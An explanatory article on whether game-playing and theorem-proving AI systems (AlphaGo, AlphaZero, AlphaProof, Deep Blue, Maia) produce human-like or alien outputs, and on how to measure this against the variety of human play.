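# Whether AI Play in Games and AI Proofs in Mathematics Look Human-Like, and How to Tell from the Outputs

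## What "alien" and "human-like" can mean, and how the systems work

The chess computer Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997. In Go, a board game with far more possible positions, no program matched the best players until March 2016, when AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Experts called some of AlphaGo's moves inhuman, especially Move 37 of the second game. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems produced proofs on mathematical questions that had been open for decades, such as the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It is hard to tell whether these systems work in ways that people would recognise, because outsiders usually have only their outputs: the moves, the proofs and any reasoning that the systems write down.

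### Four meanings of "alien"

People who call an output alien may mean any of four things:

- People would not have predicted it.
- It takes a route that people do not take.
- People cannot follow it, even afterwards and with help.
- A process unlike human thinking produced it.

"Human-like" has four meanings, each the opposite of one meaning of "alien". An output can be alien in one sense and human-like in the others, and much of the argument about these systems comes from switching between senses.

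OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2, is an example of play that was new to people but easy for them to follow. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) quotes a leading player who had lost to the program and who said that it "did things that we had never seen anybody else do". The player added that its choices made sense on sight and that professionals now largely copy its style. The paper nonetheless describes superhuman strategies in general as non-intuitive and difficult to explain, a claim that this player's account does little to support.

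A theorem from school geometry separates the meanings further. If a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, its angles at B and C are equal. Euclid proved this by extending the two sides and drawing extra triangles; a popular later proof cuts the triangle in half from the top. According to ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012), another proof appeared around 1960, supposedly discovered by a computer. It compares the triangle ABC with its own mirror image, ACB. Side AB of the triangle equals side AC of the image, side AC equals side AB of the image, and the angle at A is the same in both. If two triangles match in two sides and the angle between them, they are congruent, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

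Many people took this as a sign that computers could be creative. The proof was alien in the sense that they had not predicted it. But Pappus of Alexandria had found the same proof around 320 AD. It is also not hard to follow, although the Oxford mathematician C. L. Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) mocked it as something of an Irish bull, a statement that contradicts itself. The process did not involve running a computer. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky later said that he had produced the proof himself, simulating by hand what a machine might do.

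*From Pappus to today* (Deakin, 2016; first printed in 1990) quotes a writer who contrasted the computer's supposed feat with schools "suppressing the creative instincts of our children". ThatsMaths reports that at least one child wrote the proof in an examination and that the examiner marked it wrong. Pappus, Minsky and the child all arrived at the same short proof, and nobody could tell from the proof alone how each of them found it.

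### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group. A player captures an opponent's group, and removes it from the board, by filling the last empty intersection next to it.

Play ends when neither player wants to continue. Under the scoring described in The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught*, each player counts their stones on the board plus the empty points they have surrounded (their territory). The player with the higher total wins.

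In Go, Black has 361 choices for the opening stone and White has 360 for the reply, and there are roughly 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions. No player, human or machine, can work through them all. People instead learn larger patterns, such as the ladder, in which one side chases a group, sometimes across the whole board, by repeatedly threatening to capture it.

### How AlphaGo learned from people and then from itself

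Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, to imitate human players. They used 30 million positions from games on an online Go server and trained the network to predict the move the human had chosen. On positions kept out of training, its top prediction matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. A network of this kind is a human-imitation model, which estimates the move a person would play rather than the best move.

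The program then improved through self-play. A copy of the imitation network played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less so. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the original imitation network. The team then trained a "value network" to predict from a position alone who would win, using 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

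To choose a move in a real game, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search, a look ahead through possible continuations. The search consists of many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and works forward, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that went through the move, P is the probability the imitation network gives the move, and N is the number of earlier visits. When a simulation reaches a position the search has not yet examined, AlphaGo estimates who is ahead by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. It then updates Q for every move on the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move with the most visits.

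A search that starts from human expectations can still end on a move that hardly any person would choose, as an example with invented numbers shows. AlphaGo's successor used a fuller form of the bonus, P × √(total visits) / (1 + N), times a constant, which is 1 here. Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position. Most people would play move A, so its P is 0.60. It has 89 visits and an average result of 0.50. Its bonus is 0.60 × 10 / 90, or about 0.07, for a total of 0.57. Few people would play move B, so its P is 0.05, but its 9 visits have averaged 0.54. Its bonus is 0.05 × 10 / 10 = 0.05, for a total of 0.59. The next simulation therefore goes to B, and if B's results hold up, it will overtake A in visits.

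AlphaGo, whose moves people called inhuman, used a network trained to imitate human play to guide its search. Silver and colleagues found that this network worked better for this than the stronger network from self-play, presumably, they wrote, because people pick a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training focuses on the single best one. The version that beat Lee Sedol had larger networks but much the same design.

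### Learning without human games

Its successor did not. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It starts from random play and knows only the rules. A single network looks at a position and gives both a probability for every move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. For each move of a self-play game the program runs 1,600 simulations with this network as guide, and the visit counts give a second and usually better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

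(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term shrinks as v approaches the true result, the middle term shrinks as p approaches π, and the last term penalizes large values of the network's adjustable numbers, θ. The network learns to predict immediately what the search took longer to find. Its better predictions make the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

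AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what human players know, even though its training method was, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero*, "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Three hours into training, it chased captures much as a human beginner does. It also found the standard corner sequences of human professionals, though it later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. Ladders are among the first things people learn, but the program mastered them only late.

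Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, beat it within a day of starting training. They concluded that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". This is suggestive, but a much stronger player will choose different moves from weaker players even if it thinks the way they do. The comparison is also only between two networks, and doesn't measure how much professionals differ from one another.

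AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. The design stayed the same, but each game needed its own network, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network for shogi cannot play Go well. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compared AlphaZero with Stockfish, then a champion chess engine (a program built to play as well as possible). Stockfish judged positions by features that people had designed, such as king safety and pawn structure, and searched 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero searched 80,000 a second and lost none of their 100 games. The paper called this selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach".

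So closely related programs have been called alien for their strategy and human-like for their search. These claims are compatible, but the second holds only relative to Stockfish, because AlphaZero still examines 80,000 positions a second, which no person can do. AlphaZero also found the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself and played them often, so someone who saw only those opening moves would have had no reason to suspect that the player had never seen a human game.

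### How language models learn to reason and prove

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of human writing. This makes it a kind of human-imitation model for text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Mathematics suits this stage because a computer can check many answers.

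Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, tried the second stage with as little human guidance as possible. They rewarded a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for correct final answers and a simple layout, but did not constrain its reasoning. They argued that human examples would cap performance and rule out "non-human-like reasoning pathways". The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written reasoning (the text it produces while working, also called its chain of thought) grew longer and came to include checks, changes of approach and the word "wait".

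It was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The team therefore collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style and used them to train DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use. They also trained it to keep to one language. If DeepSeek-R1's reasoning seems human-like, that is partly because of this training.

A proof is harder to check than a final answer, which can be compared with a key. Mathematicians publish prose proofs, which leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, and correctness depends on readers agreeing that the gaps can be filled. A formal proof is written in a programming language with no steps left out, so a computer can check all of it. Most recent AI systems that write formal proofs use Lean, which is both a language and a proof checker. To write a Lean proof, a person or AI system gives commands called tactics,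 each of which changes the list of what is known and what remains to be shown. Lean builds a complete logical object from these commands, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects it. Mathlib is Lean's main library of formal proofs, written and edited largely by people.

One tactic in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is "let p := minFac (n! + 1)". In prose, this is "let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1", which opens a classic proof that there are infinitely many primes. The idea is human even if the notation is not. However, *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) notes that a terse tactic can be valid while explaining hardly anything to a reader, so a proof approved by the kernel is guaranteed to be correct but may not teach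 anyone anything.

AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues built at DeepMind, learned first from human examples and then from its own attempts, as AlphaGo did. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then learned to imitate some 300,000 steps from the human proofs in mathlib. For the main stage of training, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each with a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's, Lean checked the attempts, and the network learned from those that succeeded. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition, though it needed days of computing.

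During training, AlphaProof lost a point for every tactic it used, so shorter proofs scored higher. If its proofs look abrupt to a mathematician, this scoring is the first explanation to check.

### Measuring a difference against human variety

Surprisal measures how unexpected an output is. In bits, it is minus the base-2 logarithm of the output's predicted probability. A move with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 has about 10. In Go and chess, a model trained to imitate human players can supply the probabilities, and the surprisal then depends on how well the model predicts human moves. AlphaGo's imitation network ranked another move above the one the human played in 43% of positions, so a move can be human even if the model doesn't rank it first.

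Calling a system's outputs alien or human-like also requires specifying the human baseline, which is the body of human play or proofs they are compared with. The mirror-image proof is new relative to the school textbooks of 1960 but a rediscovery relative to the whole record of geometry.

People also differ from one another, often widely. The within-human spread is how much their outputs vary. In every comparison that follows, a difference between machine and human counts only if it is large relative to that spread.

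Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human-imitation model scores the games of five professionals, and that their moves average 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9 and 3.0 bits of surprise. The mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.37. Program A averages 2.9 bits and program B averages 4.1. Program A is less than one standard deviation above the human mean, and one of the professionals plays more surprisingly than it does. Program B is about four standard deviations above the mean and well above every player in the sample. Five players give only a rough estimate of the spread, but B's moves are probably hard to predict by human standards, though the scores don't show how B chooses them.

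Whether program A's average looks human-like depends on how much human players differ from one another, and counting more moves does not change that. If surprisal varies by about 2 bits from one move to the next, then over 10,000 moves the uncertainty in A's average is 2 / √10,000, or 0.02 bits. A's gap from the human mean is fifteen times that, so the difference is real and would be highly significant in a standard test. But the professional who averages 3.0 bits differs from the mean by even more, and by the same reasoning would not be human either.

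Proofs seldom have a single score, so the comparison is between pairs of proofs. Suppose four mathematicians independently prove the same theorem, and any two of their proofs share between 30% and 60% of their cited results. A machine's proof that shares 35% to 50% with each of theirs is as close to them as they are to each other, but one that shares 5% is not. Few theorems have four independent human proofs, however. A problem that was open until a machine solved it has none, so the baseline has to come from human proofs of closely related results.

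## One surprising move, and how human play changed after it

AlphaGo played Move 37 on March 10, 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol. Playing black, it placed a stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board, diagonally next to a white stone and one line further from the edge. Go players call this a shoulder hit, and it presses the opponent's stone towards the edge. The opponent usually extends along that stone's line and gets the points between the line and the edge, while the attacker gets influence over the centre.

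Players count lines from the edge. Lee's stone was on the fourth line and AlphaGo's was on the fifth, which by convention was too high. Each stone White adds along the third line can secure two points beneath it, but a stone on the fourth line can secure three, which professionals thought was too much to give away. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalled in an interview that players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about surprising AI behaviour, reprints his account.

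Silver remembers that players were so shocked they suspected the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. According to Google Arts & Culture, one commentator double-checked the screens and said "I think we're seeing an original move". Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten months earlier, said it was not a human move. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room at DeepMind's London office while Lucas Baker explained the match to colleagues, recalls that Baker paused, then said he would not expect to see this in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two debating what AlphaGo's plan might be.

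Move 37 was strong, but it probably didn't decide the game, although Silver credits it with the win and Google DeepMind calls it pivotal. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, analyzed the game with KataGo, a free program that plays far above human level. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning made its biggest single jump at move 50. Lee played that move, so the jump looks more like the result of his mistake than a delayed effect of Move 37, though Move 37 may have made the mistake easier to make. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would also have played Move 37, after one other exchange.

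### Lee Sedol's Move 78

Three days later, after losing the first three games, Lee played a surprising move of his own in the fourth. Playing white, he placed a wedge at move 78, putting a stone between two of AlphaGo's. AlphaGo responded with a mistake and resigned after move 180. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) quotes the professional Michael Redmond, who called the wedge "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win.

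In a statement that History of Information reproduces, DeepMind wrote that "based on our data" Move 37 and Move 78 each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The statement doesn't explain the calculation, but the estimates probably came from a human-imitation model like the one that Silver and colleagues trained. Such estimates would describe the online players the model learned from better than they would describe a world champion.

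The low estimate may also explain why AlphaGo handled the wedge so badly. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a Go forum discussion, one contributor pointed out that AlphaGo would have searched such an improbable move very little before Lee played it. In the search formula of AlphaGo's successor, an unvisited move with P at 0.0001 gets a bonus of only 0.01 after 10,000 simulations. AlphaGo nevertheless found Move 37, which had the same low estimate.

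Unlike Move 37, the wedge may not have been sound. According to the same forum discussion, two commentators that day could not make it work against correct replies. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo would have stayed comfortably ahead. Whether a move was sound does not show how human it was. Nor does a probability of 1 in 10,000 make a move inhuman, since Lee's move had that probability too.

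### How often people play such rare moves

A probability of 1 in 10,000 is a surprisal of log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. This is the probability of one particular move. The chance that a person will play some move that unlikely is much higher, because there are so many such moves on a Go board.

The board has 361 points. If 360 of them each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, their combined probability would be 3.6%. So if the model is calibrated, meaning that moves it gives a 1% chance occur 1% of the time, a person could play a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less on up to 3.6% of turns. This limit falls as the board fills up, to about 3.2% at move 37. In the sample that Cerioli and colleagues used, professional games since 2016 average about 219 moves, or 109 per player. Over a game of that length, the limit adds up to just under three such moves per player on average.

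The true number must be lower, because most points on the board are absurd places to play and a good model gives each of them a probability far below 1 in 10,000. Suppose all the moves at or below that level have a combined probability of 0.5% on each turn. A player would then have a 42% chance of making at least one such move in a game of 109 turns, and would make two or three on average over a match of five such games. On that assumption, it would not have been very surprising for Lee to play a move like the wedge at some point in the match.

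People picked Move 37 afterwards from the hundreds of moves AlphaGo made in Seoul because it had startled them. A single move that a model of human play rated as unlikely can't show whether the player makes such moves more often than people do. Showing that requires counting such moves over many games and comparing the count with how much human players differ from one another.

Rarity also doesn't distinguish a brilliant player from a hopeless one. A program choosing legal moves at random would play moves this rare on most turns. Professionals admired Move 37 because it was both rare and good, but a human-imitation model estimates only how rare it was.

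### Professional play after AlphaGo

Opinions of AlphaGo's style changed within fourteen months. In May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, the world's top player. Ke told reporters that the program's play the year before had been "pretty close to human beings", but that it now played like "the God of Go" (Fortune, 2017). By then professionals had been experimenting with early fifth-line plays for some time, according to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026). One of them, Zhou Ruiyang, told Google DeepMind (2017) that no move seemed impossible any more.

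Shin, Kim and colleagues measured the change across the profession in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They examined more than 5.8 million decisions that professionals made in the first 60 moves of their games between 1950 and 2021. For each decision, they used KataGo to simulate 10,000 continuations and compared the winning chances after the human's move with those after KataGo's choice. A smaller gap meant a better decision. After allowing for differences between players, they found that decision quality hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply from about 2016 or 2017.

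They also measured novelty. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not in any earlier game in their data, and subtracted its number from 60. A game scores 50 if that move is move 10, and 40 if it is move 20. Scores should drift down over time, because each new game has more old ones to repeat. They did drift down until the new programs arrived, then jumped because players were leaving known sequences earlier.

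These new moves also improved. Before 2016, a game's first novel move was on average 0.61 points worse on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and the novel ones by 1.11, narrowing the gap to 0.09. Shin and colleagues suggest that novelty helped raise the quality of play. The evidence for that is weaker because each game has only one such move, so most of the overall gain must have come from the others.

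Players may simply have memorized what the programs do. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of all human decisions matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining 60% improved too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had entered a sequence that was new to the record. Decisions at moves 21 to 50 still improved.
- Players also improved in their replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorized sequence would no longer help.

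Memorization of whole sequences can't explain all of this, but imitation may still account for a good part of it. A player who copied another engine, or KataGo's second choice, would count here as having departed from the AI's move. And because KataGo evaluated the moves, professionals who trained with similar programs may have scored better partly by learning to favor the same kinds of moves.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment in South Korea that gives good evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Players in the army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Human choices have also moved towards those of the machines. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports how often a program similar to AlphaGo Zero chose the same moves as the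 human players in 300 years of games. Agreement increased over the centuries and rose steeply after 2017, when such a program became public.

The slow rise before 2017 shows that people were already heading towards the same moves by themselves, since there was no AI play yet to imitate. After 2017, professional games are no longer independent evidence of what people would do without machines. A model trained on games from 2015 would give the same move a different probability than one trained on games from 2025, so an estimate like DeepMind's should state when its training games were played.

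### Openings over four centuries

Changes in the opening were smaller. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. It classifies them mainly by the first two moves, which largely determine the type of game that follows. Players have used 256 different pairs, but the eight most common account for 90% of games.

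To track change, Beheim compared each year's mix of openings with that of the year before (with longer periods for older games), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are an opening's shares in the two years, and M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is the sum over all openings of

½ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Q log₂(Q / M).

It is 0 if every opening has the same share in both years and 1 if the two years have no opening in common. If one opening falls from 60% to 40% and the other rises from 40% to 60%, it is about 0.03.

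The divergence spiked in 2018 and soon fell back to the level of the years before AlphaGo. Beheim also mapped games by the similarity of their first 50 moves and found no new clusters after 2016. Openings changed much more in the early 1930s, when young Japanese professionals experimented with radical new ones. Beheim concludes that AI changed openings only incrementally. Programs that learned without human games played much the same openings as people, which suggests people had already found good ones. He adds that AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to professionals in 1916 and "totally alien" to players of the feudal era.

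Ke Jie took a more pessimistic view after losing all three games of the 2017 match. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his remark that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong". Beheim's evidence is against this for the first few moves, but Ke may have been closer to the truth about later play.

Beheim's results are compatible with the jump in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because a game can begin with the most popular pair of moves and still leave all known sequences by move 8. A fifth-line shoulder hit at move 37 would not show up in a comparison of the first two moves, and would have little effect on a comparison of 50 moves. The divergence measure compares each year with the one before, so its fall after 2018 means that openings were changing more slowly, not that players had gone back to the openings of 2015.

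### Strategic tension

Cerioli and colleagues studied how much the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. They call this strategic tension and calculate it for each position in four steps.

1. KataGo estimates who will own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black.
2. The program divides the board into units. Some are connected groups of stones, and the others are contested zones, areas of empty points whose owner is still unclear.
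3. It adds a stone at a random empty point, and KataGo estimates the ownership again. After several trials, two units have a strong link if their ownership tends to shift together.
4. It puts all the links in a table and takes the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that is high when many units depend strongly on each other at once.

The strength of the link between units i and j is

w = e<sup>−d/L</sup> × |average of Δ<sub>i</sub>Δ<sub>j</sub>| × √(E<sub>i</sub>E<sub>j</sub>) / 19.

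Here d is the distance between the units, L is a length that shrinks as the board fills, and Δ is the shift in a unit's ownership. E depends on how many free points a group touches or how large a zone is. To illustrate the eigenvalue, suppose four groups form two separate pairs, with a link of strength 1 inside each pair. The tension is then 1. If each group is instead linked to the other three with strength 1, the tension is 3, and a single stone could upset all four.

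Random play had the most tension for most of the game, because scattered stones leave many weak groups. Among players with a strategy, engines from open computer tournaments had the most tension, well above Leela Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. Around the middle of the game, Leela Zero was slightly above the professionals of 2016 to 2026, who were in turn above the professionals of 2000 to 2015. By this measure, professionals have moved towards the strong engines.

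Beginners' games also have high tension, so high tension alone is not a sign of a machine. Beginners crowd their stones together and fight over everything, which produces more tension than random play, and the tension declines as players improve. The tournament engines ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, and lopsided games tend to be more violent. Cerioli and colleagues allowed for this by comparing games with similar final margins, and the engines still scored higher than people. Leela Zero is still the cleaner comparison. Its tension is only slightly higher than that of modern professionals, and the difference is tiny compared with the gap between professionals and beginners. How it compares with the differences among professionals is unclear, because the error bars show only the uncertainty in each group's average.

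Tension in professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007 and began to climb in about 2008, years before AlphaGo. It peaked in 2016 to 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the climb to early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, and the only evidence for the link is that the dates are close. Online play, which had been spreading since the 1990s, could also have contributed. AlphaGo and its successors could plausibly have caused the later surge, but not the whole rise.

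Professionals have not become more like the engines in simpler habits. The tournament engines play further from the previous move than professionals do, closer to the edge, and less often in contact with enemy stones. Since 2016, professionals have moved slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures. Leela Zero was close to the human values anyway. Cerioli and colleagues also generated artificial games that copied the tournament engines' spatial habits without looking ahead, and these had lower tension than games generated from human habits. The engines' high tension therefore seems to come from how they coordinate distant stones. The tension scores suggest that professionals learned a good deal from engines, which would be missed by measuring only distances and contacts.

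### Surprising strategies in other games

Dharna and colleagues' collection includes several strategies that surprised experts in other games. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em. With $100 in the pot, a person might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if feeling adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Noam Brown, who led the project, recalls professionals with the second-best possible hand sitting for five minutes, unable to decide whether Libratus was bluffing. The professionals lost even though they received a record each evening of all the cards the program had held that day. Bets larger than the pot have since become much more popular in high-stakes poker.

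Meta's program Diplodocus plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players may not talk. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but when Diplodocus played Germany it built fleets and left its western border weak. Playing England in one game, it abandoned its whole homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in an extremely strong position. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who faced the program, now heads for the regions it favoured when under attack. He still won't play its full German opening, although he suspects it would improve his average result, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he could have done well in.

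Dharna and colleagues attribute such differences to the programs' objectives. Training rewards the best average result, whereas people often guard against the worst one. A player can therefore look alien because it handles risk unusually, even if its reasoning is ordinary. Diplodocus shocked human experts although it had learned partly from human play.

In poker and Go, experts already knew the type of move and had a low opinion of it. Strong poker players had dismissed the overbet because weak players bet everything for no good reason. Go players had a name for the shoulder hit and a rule about where to use it. The programs' play mainly showed that experts had misjudged familiar moves. A surprisal score cannot distinguish moves that people never think of from moves that they consider and reject, because a human-imitation model gives both a low probability.

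Dharna and colleagues chose their stories because they were surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often game programs depart from human strategy. In one story, a learning system called M-FOS arrived at "extortion" strategies for repeated games, which let one player secure a larger share of the gains than the other. Human theorists had described these strategies about ten years earlier. If they hadn't yet done so, the M-FOS result would have been recorded as an idea no human had had.

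### Whether a move that people can learn was ever alien

Professionals now play moves that once looked like an operator's mistake. Such moves were unfamiliar, but they were not alien if "alien" means beyond human understanding. In the data of Shin and colleagues, players improved in new positions by more than memorizing AlphaGo's moves would explain. They had evidently understood something about when such moves work, even if they could not put it into words.

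Move 37 was surprising in the sense that it was extremely unlikely by the standards of human play in March 2016, and nothing people learned afterwards changes that. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* gives the move as a prominent example of knowledge that machines have and humans lack. That was a fair description on the day of the game, but it should now be in the past tense because professionals play fifth-line shoulder hits themselves.

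We also can't infer much about how a move was found from the fact that people learned to play it. AlphaGo found Move 37 by tree search, but a professional who plays a similar shoulder hit today may do so because it feels right after years of practice with engines.

Human games also give a biased sample of what engines do, because people adopt the strategies they can use and leave out those that are too complicated for them. Professionals could play more and more like engines in the parts of the game they can manage, while the rest of engine play stayed just as foreign. A player's refusal to adopt a strategy also doesn't prove that people can't use it, since Zijlstra understands the German opening but dislikes the risk. A more direct test is to pick out ideas that people have not adopted and try to teach them, as researchers have done with chess grandmasters and concepts from AlphaZero.

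## Comparing whole games with human play

A set of complete games provides far more evidence than one surprising move, but only if the games are compared systematically with human play. Chess players have often tried to tell people from machines from the moves alone, and they are not very good at it.

### Kasparov's suspicions about Deep Blue

In May 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played six games in New York against Deep Blue, an IBM computer built to examine about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov won the first game, but Deep Blue's 44th move puzzled him. According to an essay from the University of Houston, he spent the evening on it and concluded that the machine was calculating more deeply than he could follow. *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a history of the match, attributes the move to a bug that left the program unable to choose one.

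In the second game, Kasparov left some pawns for Deep Blue to take. Chess programs of the time usually took material when they could, and a queen move would have won two pawns but made Kasparov's pieces more active. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pawn, then moved its bishop to e4, which blocked Kasparov's only chance of counterplay, and went on to win. Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* reports that Kasparov said he knew how computers played, that only the world's top players could find the bishop move, and that a machine capable of finding it would not have missed the easy draw that Deep Blue allowed him at the end. He suggested that people might have been choosing Deep Blue's moves.

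The program's search accounts for both the brilliant move and the oversight. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the decision instead of its usual three, because its estimate of the queen move fell as it looked further ahead. Black's compensation for the pawns was within reach of the search, and the drawing sequence was slightly too long for it. (Kasparov missed the draw too, and resigned.)

Schaeffer and Plaat thought that few people shown this game would have guessed that White was the computer. In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2015) found that the top engines of the day all chose Deep Blue's pawn exchange, which had looked too human for a machine in 1997. Kasparov had compared Deep Blue with the computers he knew, which were a poor guide to a much faster one. He took the accusation back in 2016.

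Later in 1997, Kasparov made the opposite accusation while playing several opponents at once over the internet. Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, reports that he refused to continue against one team because he was sure it was using a computer. The team's captain denied it and pointed out that the players had been under observation the whole time. Hartston printed the moves and admitted that he didn't know who was right.

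### A blind test with four kinds of opponent

In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) tested whether chess players could tell a human opponent from an engine. Each of 24 players played eight fast games against hidden opponents and said after each game whether the opponent was a person or an engine. Every opponent took ten seconds per move, so players couldn't use timing to tell them apart. The opponents were a person, Stockfish at full strength, Stockfish at a low setting, and Maia, a chess model that imitates human play. Chess ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. The human opponent was rated about 1136, and this version of Maia imitated players rated about 1100.

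| Opponent | Games in which players judged it human (of 48) |
|---|---|
| Person | 34 |
| Maia | 33 |
| Stockfish, low setting | 18 |
| Stockfish, full strength | 12 |

The players were right in 115 of the 192 games, or 60%. Answering "engine" every time would have been right in 75% of games, because three of the four opponents were engines, but the players had no way of knowing that. They identified Stockfish as an engine much more often than Maia, which they took for a person almost exactly as often as they did the human opponent.

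The players' reasons contradicted one another. Some took a mistake as proof of a human opponent, while others took a similar mistake as a sign of a weak engine. The participants had an average rating of 1564, so they usually beat the person and Maia and usually lost to Stockfish. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led them to call strong opponents machines and weak ones people.

### A procedure for comparing games

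A fairer comparison has four steps:

1. Match the playing strength of the machine and the people as closely as possible.
2. Choose the human baseline: whose games, from which years, at what speed, and with what assurance that people really played them.
3. Score every move under a human-imitation model and under an engine, which shows how good the move is or how likely an engine would be to play it.
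4. Add up the evidence over all the moves, and compare the total with the totals of individual human players.

Researchers can't fully match a superhuman program with human players of equal strength, because nobody plays at its level. They can weaken the program, which may change its style of play, or compare it with the best human players and accept that part of any difference comes from strength.

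### Maia and the failure of weakened engines

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, examined how weakening a chess engine affects its play. They sorted games from Lichess, a free chess site, into nine bands by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, and measured how often different programs chose the move that the person had played. They excluded the first ten moves of each game (five per player), because people often know those by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

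Versions of Stockfish with limited search matched 33% to 41% of human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the version with the deepest search was the best predictor even of fairly weak players, whom it would have easily beaten. Shallow search therefore does not make an engine play like a weak person, and an engine can have the same results as a club player while making quite different moves.

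Leela Chess Zero, a public re-creation of AlphaZero, did better. Its strongest version matched up to 46% of human moves, but no version predicted players at one skill level much better than players at another.

Maia uses the same type of network as AlphaZero but is trained on human games instead of self-play. It has nine versions, each trained on 12 million games from a different rating band. Maia doesn't look ahead and plays the move its network predicts a person would be most likely to make. The versions matched between 46% and 52.9% of human moves, and each was most accurate for players at or just above the level it was trained on. Adding a small tree search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

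A match rate of 53% is closer to the maximum possible than it may seem, because people of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position. If 60% of them would play one move and 40% another, no program can predict more than 60% of their choices in that position.

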